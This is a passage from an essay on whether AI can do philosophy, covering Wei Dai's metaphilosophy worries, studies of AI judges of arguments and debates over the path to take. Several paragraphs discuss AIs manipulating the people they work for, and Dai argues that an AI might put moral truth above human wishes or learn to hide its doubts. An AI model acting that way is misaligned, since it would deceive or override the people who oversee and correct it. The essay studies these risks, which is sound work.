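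In one failure, Claude Opus 4 gave a bad critique an overall score of 0.9 out of 1 and praised its precision, while three human raters gave it between 0 and 0.05. The critique was of an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The critique's objection was that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what someone believes. The moral claim enters with the second premise, which implies that Bertie ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes he ought to do.

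Cooper and colleagues also found that critiques written by models were disproportionately weak, partly because they deliberately added model-written critiques on which the best AI judges disagreed. The scores may overstate how good the judges are, since the researchers' own long critiques were almost always strong and had a recognizable style.

Results from neighbouring fields are worse. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built TASTE, a test in which models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers settled on the final labels after discussing their disagreements. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 matched the labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, guessing would often score five points above or below 50%, so even 60% is only modest evidence of skill. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared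 automated judges, including several language models and specially trained reward models, with 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas. None of the judges performed well.

Together, these studies cast doubt on the hope that evaluation would be the easy part. However, they looked at safety proposals and scientific ideas, not philosophy, and experts may judge those partly by whether they would work in practice. The 2019 forecast of "impossible" now looks too strong for proposing philosophical ideas, but nobody has properly tested updating.

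### Bad hands and false confidence

In January 2024, in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai compared AI's difficulty with philosophy to image generators' difficulty with hands, which they often drew with six fingers or two thumbs. Good pictures of hands made up a small part of the training data, and much of the rest was unhelpful. Developers can address this because they can photograph more hands, people understand hand anatomy, and anyone can spot a bad hand. Philosophy has the same data problem, but good philosophy is slow to produce, and people don't understand the principles behind it and can't easily tell whether a model is improving.

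A commenter objected that this is one case of a general problem. Developers who train AI on human approval reward outputs that look good, whether philosophical arguments or economic policies, so the commenter thought it would be more productive to work on the problem as a whole. Dai replied that a society can probably recover from bad economic policies, but people might use new technology to lock in their present values permanently, perhaps to show loyalty to a religion or ideology. This is a good reason to care more about philosophical mistakes, but it doesn't show that philosophy needs a separate solution. Still, a general method that relies on checking results later would help little with philosophy.

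The commenter also expected people to notice if AIs were bad at philosophy and refuse to hand them power. Dai worried that AIs might seem to improve more than they really had. In early 2024 he thought almost nobody trusted AIs to do philosophy, but that many people might if AIs became more convincing, and that those people could be hard to dissuade. The ratings that Meng and colleagues collected make this worry more pressing. Dai suggested that researchers could test how much ordinary training improves a model's philosophical reasoning. They could also train a model purely to persuade, then use the difference between its internal settings and the original's to build an AI that relies less on persuasive tricks.

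### Whether skill in science carries over

Philosophy may need no special effort if it is much like other sciences. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, posted in April 2026, infers this from Williamson's view that philosophy is a science, as mathematics is, and that its methods are no more unusual than those of other sciences. On this view, thousands of researchers advance philosophy in small steps, so many copies of an AI could presumably do the same. However, the post concludes that Dai is more likely to be right.

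Dai wrote in 2023 that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that it would be suspicious if the same AI methods suited both equally well. He has also remarked that cryptography is full of intelligent, careful thinkers, most of whom do not seem to be particularly good philosophers. Someone replying to the April post asked why mathematics has set theory and science has a formal theory of prediction, however imperfect, while philosophy has nothing similar.

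Even if Williamson is right about philosophy's place among the sciences, that might not help AI developers much. They need a way for a model to detect its mistakes. Mathematicians can use proofs instead of experiments to check their work, but a moral theory can be badly wrong without failing any test.

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, is more hopeful. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, he puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He ranks current models above most undergraduates but below PhD students. He also points out that evolution never selected people for solving philosophical puzzles, yet general intelligence gave them some ability to do so, and something similar might happen with AI.

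He describes two ways to help it along. In the "escalating ladder", human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the improved AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This depends on judges being able to recognize philosophy better than their own. People can often do that, but not always. Checking that a chess move is the best one available, for example, can be as hard as finding it. Each generation would also be trained to please the one before, so a mistake shared by the first judges could persist through every later generation.

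The other plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligent AIs with different rules of reasoning, for example about how much to trust intuition or prefer simple theories. They would test the AIs on mathematics, science and forecasting, then trust the best performer's answers to questions nobody can check. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the best methods for checkable questions may not be the best for philosophy, and that moral knowledge may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

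Cooper and colleagues found that models with greater general ability were better judges of arguments, as one would expect if philosophical skill comes with intelligence. But letting a model reason at length before answering had little effect on its judgments and sometimes made them worse. The researchers' best guess was that developers train this kind of reasoning mostly on mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't transfer well. If so, it is risky to choose a model for philosophical work based on its success on problems with checkable answers.

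### Human-like philosophy and the conflict with alignment

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) in a personal capacity. Like Dai, he sees philosophy as a way of handling unfamiliar cases, and he expects that AIs will have to do this often. Unlike Dai, he expects sufficiently advanced AIs to gain the ability by default. He thinks a superintelligent AI would know how humans would reason about a new moral question, so the main challenge is getting it to reason that way itself. He calls the goal "human-like" philosophy because there may be no objectively correct way to extend ethical concepts, only ways that people would endorse.

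Carlsmith agrees that a good future probably requires right answers to many philosophical questions, but he denies that people need those answers now, or even a procedure for finding them. Nobody needs subtle philosophy to see that an AI should not kill people or escape its developers' control. So developers could first build AIs that avoid such obvious wrongs, and later use them to help with harder questions. In many cases, an AI that was unsure could ask.

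Carlsmith makes an important exception for manipulation. Even the AIs that help with this research may be able to manipulate the people they work for in ways those people cannot understand. To avoid doing so, an AI would need to apply the concept of manipulation to new cases as humans would want. Carlsmith therefore accepts that some difficult philosophy can't wait, and much the same philosophy is needed to address Dai's worries about value corruption.

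Dai thinks more philosophical questions may be urgent. He has described a well-meaning AI that, in a fast-moving world, has to decide which alliances to join, how to respond to threats, how to modify itself and whether to grant requests that may harm its user. The user may be a poor philosopher, and the AI may not yet be able to predict what the user would conclude after long thought. Asking the user first is a good policy only when there is time and the user can give a useful answer.

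Dai later argued that training an AI to be aligned could make it worse at philosophy. Since philosophers have not settled what values are, a competent reasoner should be uncertain too. If moral truth is objective, an AI might have a duty to follow it even against human wishes. If an agent's real values are whatever it would endorse after reflection, the AI's values may differ from ours. An AI that took these possibilities seriously could not be certain that it should always serve humans. Training that rewards such certainty might teach it to dismiss moral realism, to avoid applying its doubts to itself, or to hide them.

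The argument is weaker against developers who don't demand certainty. An AI could doubt that human judgement is always right and still accept correction, because its own judgement might be wrong too. Dai's prediction about training is more worrying, though he supports it with reasoning rather than an experiment. A commenter suggested avoiding the conflict by dividing the work. One system would do philosophical research without treating itself as an agent, others would give strategic advice to people and institutions, and simple tools would follow instructions. That might remove the pressure on the research system to reach convenient conclusions. But the people receiving the advice would still have to decide which conclusions to act on, and might not be good enough philosophers to choose well.

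## How to tell that the problem is solved, and whether to work on it now

One commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* did not see how anyone could know that they had solved metaphilosophy. Dai's own comparison makes this harder, because if philosophers never really know when they have reached a correct answer, they also wouldn't know whether they were right to conclude that people now understand philosophy.

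As a test, the commenter suggested that researchers build better and better models of philosophical reasoning, and compare them with each other and with examples of human reasoning kept out of their training. Two models would count as agreeing if each judged the other's answer acceptable and not disastrous to act on, even if their answers differed. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, and also agreed with people reasoning in protected conditions, humanity could act on whatever most of the models accepted. The commenter hoped this would work fairly early, but admitted that the hope was "not well justified and possibly motivated".

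Dai's standard was to understand philosophy itself at least as well as people understand mathematics or science, and ideally better, since he saw gaps in the current understanding of science too. He thought the commenter's plan could turn out well, but that it was much riskier than either reaching that understanding or relying on protected human reasoning.

### Agreement among models

Dai worried mainly that all the models might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems. Nobody would test for this, because nobody would have realized that those problems exist.

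As a made-up example, suppose five models are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong together on one question in 100,000, and a majority is wrong on slightly under 1%. If they are all wrong on exactly the same questions, both rates are 10%.

Even a small shared blind spot can cause most of the joint failures. Suppose every model gets the same 2% of questions wrong, and that errors on all other questions are independent. Each model could be wrong 10% of the time overall, but all five would be wrong together at least 2% of the time, and adding fifteen more models would not bring that rate below 2%. If the researchers' tests included no questions from the blind spot, each model would seem to be wrong about 8% of the time, and the researchers would calculate that all five fail together about four times in a million.

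Models that learn from much the same books and articles are likely to share blind spots with one another and with the people who check them. The inventors of utilitarianism and of Bayesian decision theory all missed problems that others later found. Dai describes a similar experience in his 2023 post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*. At about twenty, he thought that probability theory, together with a suitable starting assumption, elegantly solved the philosophy of science. Then he came across puzzles about copying and forgetting, which exposed a gap that no number of test questions about dice or the weather would have revealed. For example, if a machine will copy someone overnight, what probability should that person, on waking, give to being the copy?

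Human reasoning may not be a reliable standard either. The commenter doubted that anyone could describe a reasoning process that would certainly reach the right outcome if protected and left to run forever. Dai thought this looked manageable. He imagined putting some of the best AI researchers and philosophers in a safe environment, with good rules for how they treat each other and no time pressure, and letting them delegate to other reasoning processes if they wished. He had not worked out the details. A participant in a 2026 discussion shared the worry that the results of any long reflection would depend on its rules, and that there would be no obvious way to choose between several plausible sets.

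The test could also reject correct answers. Another commenter in 2019 preferred an AI that can't do philosophy, fearing that one that can would reach alien conclusions, such as that insects matter more than humans. Most models and most people would reject that conclusion, so it would fail the test whether or not it was true. Forethought discussed a similar danger in a later interview with Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog. If developers select against moral reasoning that strikes humans as weird, they could lock in something mediocre.

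Adelstein and his interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, also asked whether people could tell that an AI was better than every human at philosophy. A reader of the April 2026 post on Williamson had asked what happens if no one can follow the AI's arguments. He does not understand quantum field theory, but he trusts it because some people do. He thought that if no human understood an argument and other AIs endorsed it, people would have to accept it. Agreement among models would then be the only evidence, and such evidence is weakest when all the models have learned from similar material.

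An explicit account of philosophical reasoning would be easier to check, because people could examine its assumptions directly. Dai found the flaw in his ideal Bayesian agent this way, from its definition alone. But whoever writes such an account might still overlook a bad assumption, as Dai did at twenty.

Such an account is hard to imagine, but that may not mean much. Before anyone invented logic, a person might have thought that a proof is good only insofar as people happen to find it convincing. One commenter pointed out that even a correct account might not settle many philosophical questions. What exists and what people can know seem to depend on each other, so fully understanding philosophy might include discovering that it has no secure starting point.

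### Whether to answer other questions first

Another way to make progress might be to solve ordinary philosophical problems before working on metaphilosophy. The commenter who feared alien conclusions doubted that working on metaphilosophy instead would make anything easier. People would doubt that someone who couldn't understand mathematics could contribute much by working on meta-mathematics instead.

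Another commenter in the thread doubted that people could solve metaphilosophy before solving a good number of problems in decision theory, metaphysics and epistemology. The commenter argued that people would need to know a great deal about a hard philosophical problem, or similar ones, to be confident that a particular computation would solve it. The commenter also distinguished solving a problem from automating the solution. Most people can walk, but programming a robot to walk is difficult. Similarly, people can discover electricity without understanding science well enough to explain how a reasoner could have discovered it and been confident of the result.

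The same commenter described the most hopeful path they could see. In it, a community of philosophers makes great progress on many problems and notices that a few procedures, which the commenter called "generators", produce many of the solutions. One generator might translate a problem into a standard form and then solve it in that form. If the philosophers also found good reasons to expect their generators to work on new problems, they would have solved metaphilosophy.

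Decision theory already contains something like a generator. A farmer considering crop insurance and a doctor choosing a treatment can both list their options, the possible outcomes, and how likely and how good each outcome is, then choose the option with the best average result. It is less clear how to apply this method when the decision-maker has exact copies who will choose as she does. She can treat their choices as fixed or as varying with her own, and this can change which action comes out best. So the hardest part of the commenter's plan is probably showing that a generator will work on unfamiliar problems.

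Dai thought he and this commenter mostly agreed, but he gave more weight to other paths. A general class of problems may be easier to understand than some of the problems in it. For example, people could program an AI with a good decision theory, and it could solve a complicated decision problem that they barely understand. He also thought the comparison with walking proved little, because people already know how to do philosophy but are very slow at it.

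Dai has a point about the order of work, since engineers did not have to become better walkers before they could build walking robots. But the comparison also suggests that a skill can be very hard to explain, even for people who have it. Decision theory grew out of gambling problems, which suggests working on particular problems and general methods together.

### Leaving metaphilosophy to AI

A commenter compared building an AI to solve hard philosophical problems to passing a hot potato from one hand to the other. Suppose a researcher wants to explain qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. She can't do it herself, so she sets out to build a superintelligent AI that can. To make sure she can control it, she first has to specify human values, and she soon finds that this requires saying something about qualia. If she just makes an assumption, that assumption will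 probably affect the AI's answer.

She can avoid the circularity if controlling an AI takes less philosophy than the problem she wants it to solve. The commenter accepted that limited tools could help, and already used Google Scholar to find articles about qualia, but worried about an AI making decisions based on philosophy that no human could understand. The same circularity affects Shah's hope that AI could help with a theory of value corruption.

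In another LessWrong discussion, a participant argued that metaphilosophy and AI control are separate problems. He tentatively expected philosophical errors to do only modest harm in total over the next subjective century, meaning a hundred years as experienced by those living through them. He said he might be more enthusiastic about metaphilosophy research if he changed his mind about this.

His view is reasonable if people can correct their early mistakes later. But value corruption could affect the people who are supposed to correct those mistakes, and they might then use their later philosophy to defend their corrupted values.

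### Neglect and urgency

By 2019, nine years after he first warned that people had only decades, Dai did not expect anyone to solve metaphilosophy before advanced AI arrived. He still thought it worth trying, because a small chance of success could bring a very large benefit. He also thought someone had to work on the problem to produce evidence that it is hard. Without that evidence, he didn't know how to persuade people to accept sacrifices such as halting technological progress.

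Wei Dai did not expect the evidence from failed attempts to be very persuasive, and he was probably right. If a handful of people try and fail, others can easily conclude that too few people tried, or that the wrong people did.

Dai later wrote in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a running thread of his brief posts, that one or more serious risks from AI probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause in its development, perhaps of several decades. One of these risks is that AI will manipulate people, and defending them may require solving metaphilosophy. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai listed work on metaphilosophy as one use for a pause. So he hopes that research on metaphilosophy will help justify a pause, and that a pause will give researchers more time. Neither point will persuade someone who doubts that metaphilosophy matters, but Dai also has other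 reasons for a pause, including the welfare of AIs and the concentration of power.

*Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* asks why almost nobody else is working on the subject. Dai became interested in science at about ten, then in the philosophy of science, probability theory, decision theory and, at about 35, metaphilosophy. Each step seemed obvious to him, but he estimated that 90–99% of the people who had come that far didn't take it. Over the four steps from science to metaphilosophy, that would leave between one person in ten thousand and one in a hundred million. If this is right, most people never got far enough to consider metaphilosophy, let alone decide against it.

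Dai found the lack of interest among AI safety researchers easier to explain. He described the views of four people he knew, without naming them. One was fairly confident that the first human-level AI would gain a large lead, and that if it was aligned, it could quickly copy human minds into software and leave the philosophical questions to those copies. Another thought making AIs good at philosophy would be easy and had an idea for how to do it, but was too busy to publish it. A third kept metaphilosophy in the back of their mind while working on other things. The fourth thought it was important and too neglected, but believed they personally could contribute more to making AIs do what their users intend.

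Four acquaintances are a small sample, and none of them seems to have told Dai that the problem was unimportant. But their reasons for not working on it could apply to nearly everyone in the field, so almost nobody might work on it even if many people take it seriously. Dai had also listened to every recent podcast on AI risk he could find and heard nobody mention the problem. He considered offering a prize with his own money but was reluctant, partly because he worried that paying for attention would send the wrong signal about the idea's merits.

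### Feedback, right answers and survival

The longest reply to the 2023 post came from someone who was deeply interested in these questions but was building a company instead. He thought metaphilosophy was a "hopelessly broad" concept, since anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem will eventually reach it. He also thought people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they regularly test them against reality. Physicists build particle accelerators for this reason, and he suggested philosophers should build institutions or new technology, or try to persuade people of things. He said doing so had taught him more about his own values than reading and thinking could have in the same time.

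Dai asked which philosophical questions building an institution would clarify, and who had succeeded in this way before. The commenter gave no historical example, and asked instead what kinds of question people can make progress on without such contact with reality. Mathematics may be one example, but mathematicians get frequent feedback of another kind by checking their proofs. So the objection is strong against philosophers who never test their ideas against anything that could show them wrong. But running a company wouldn't show whether copied minds are conscious, and Dai most fears mistakes about questions of that type.

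The same critic suspected there may be no correct way to do philosophy. Dai said he had considered this and wished more people would study it. Another participant pointed out that the lack of a correct method could make the work more urgent. A sufficiently capable AI might discover a correct method if one exists, but otherwise people have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they hand decisions to AIs smarter than they are. The critic thought this was reasonable, but believed that the best way to do this was to improve how the world coordinates and reasons, and that this improvement would take time humanity did not yet have.

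The critic's most practical objection was that metaphilosophy is important but less urgent than AI safety and government regulation, because he thought everyone would die without very rapid progress on those. Dai replied that death is not the worst possible outcome, and that from a selfish point of view he was somewhat more afraid of surviving into a dystopia run by AIs aligned only in a narrow technical sense than of dying. The critic considered futures with vast suffering extremely unlikely, and thought ordinary decent values would be enough to prevent most of them.

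Dai also chose metaphilosophy because he had thought since 2012 that studying it was less likely to do harm than anything else he could work on in AI. That is a good reason for one cautious person to choose the subject, but it gives little guidance on how many others should do the same. The objection about survival is stronger on that question. Most people concerned about AI should probably work on more immediate dangers, but this doesn't mean nobody should work on metaphilosophy.

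### Attention in 2026

Interest has grown somewhat since then. In the January 2024 discussion of *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, a commenter said that working on something as unusual as metaphilosophy takes financial security and a disregard for status. Ten days later, the same commenter added that MacAskill had started looking into neglected AI problems other than alignment and might found a research institution.

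Dai's own approach has changed too. In 2019 he thought someone had to try to solve metaphilosophy directly. In a later exchange with a philosopher, he wrote that trying to solve philosophical problems in AI safety directly was very hard and probably not the best use of time. Instead, he wanted philosophers to help AI researchers and decision-makers see what the problems are. In his 2026 interview with Forethought, he and Moorhouse discussed "illegible problems", crucial issues that almost nobody has noticed. They also discussed whether AIs' wisdom will inevitably lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science, and whether a good future requires philosophical agreement or only well-designed institutions.

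People who notice metaphilosophy still disagree about how much of it to attempt. In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that many philosophical problems have no fully general solution and that Dai needed to narrow his aims dramatically. The participant thought securing 80–90% of the future's value through a mixture of philosophy and politics would be far easier than securing all of it. He also worried that people would define a problem too broadly to solve, then use the lack of a solution to justify an expensive pause in AI without showing why the problem mattered so much.

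That is a fair warning about Dai's plan to treat failure as evidence. But the opposing participant made a good case for keeping some broad research. If people may be badly wrong in how they judge plans, they should not rely entirely on the plans they judge best. He asked whether even one full-time researcher would be too many. His opponent agreed that some work on metaphilosophy was worthwhile. His opponent also thought Forethought was already doing such work, but he denied this.

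Researchers can also divide the subject into smaller projects. In the discussion of *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, one participant suggested looking for what philosophical problems have in common, finding explicit methods for some of them, or explaining what people do when they make slow progress on confusing questions. None of these requires a method that solves everything. Researchers can also succeed at one and fail at the others, which weakens the complaint that the subject is hopelessly broad.

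The participant who defended broad research disliked the word "metaphilosophy" because it invites people to apply their old assumptions about philosophy to a project meant to be different. He added that Plato, Kant and Hegel were already doing metaphilosophy, and that many people see anyone who uses the word as someone to avoid. This is a problem for Dai if he wants more people to recognize the issue. The critic's suggested replacements included "rigorous epistemology" and "taking responsibility", but neither would give a newcomer much idea of the subject.
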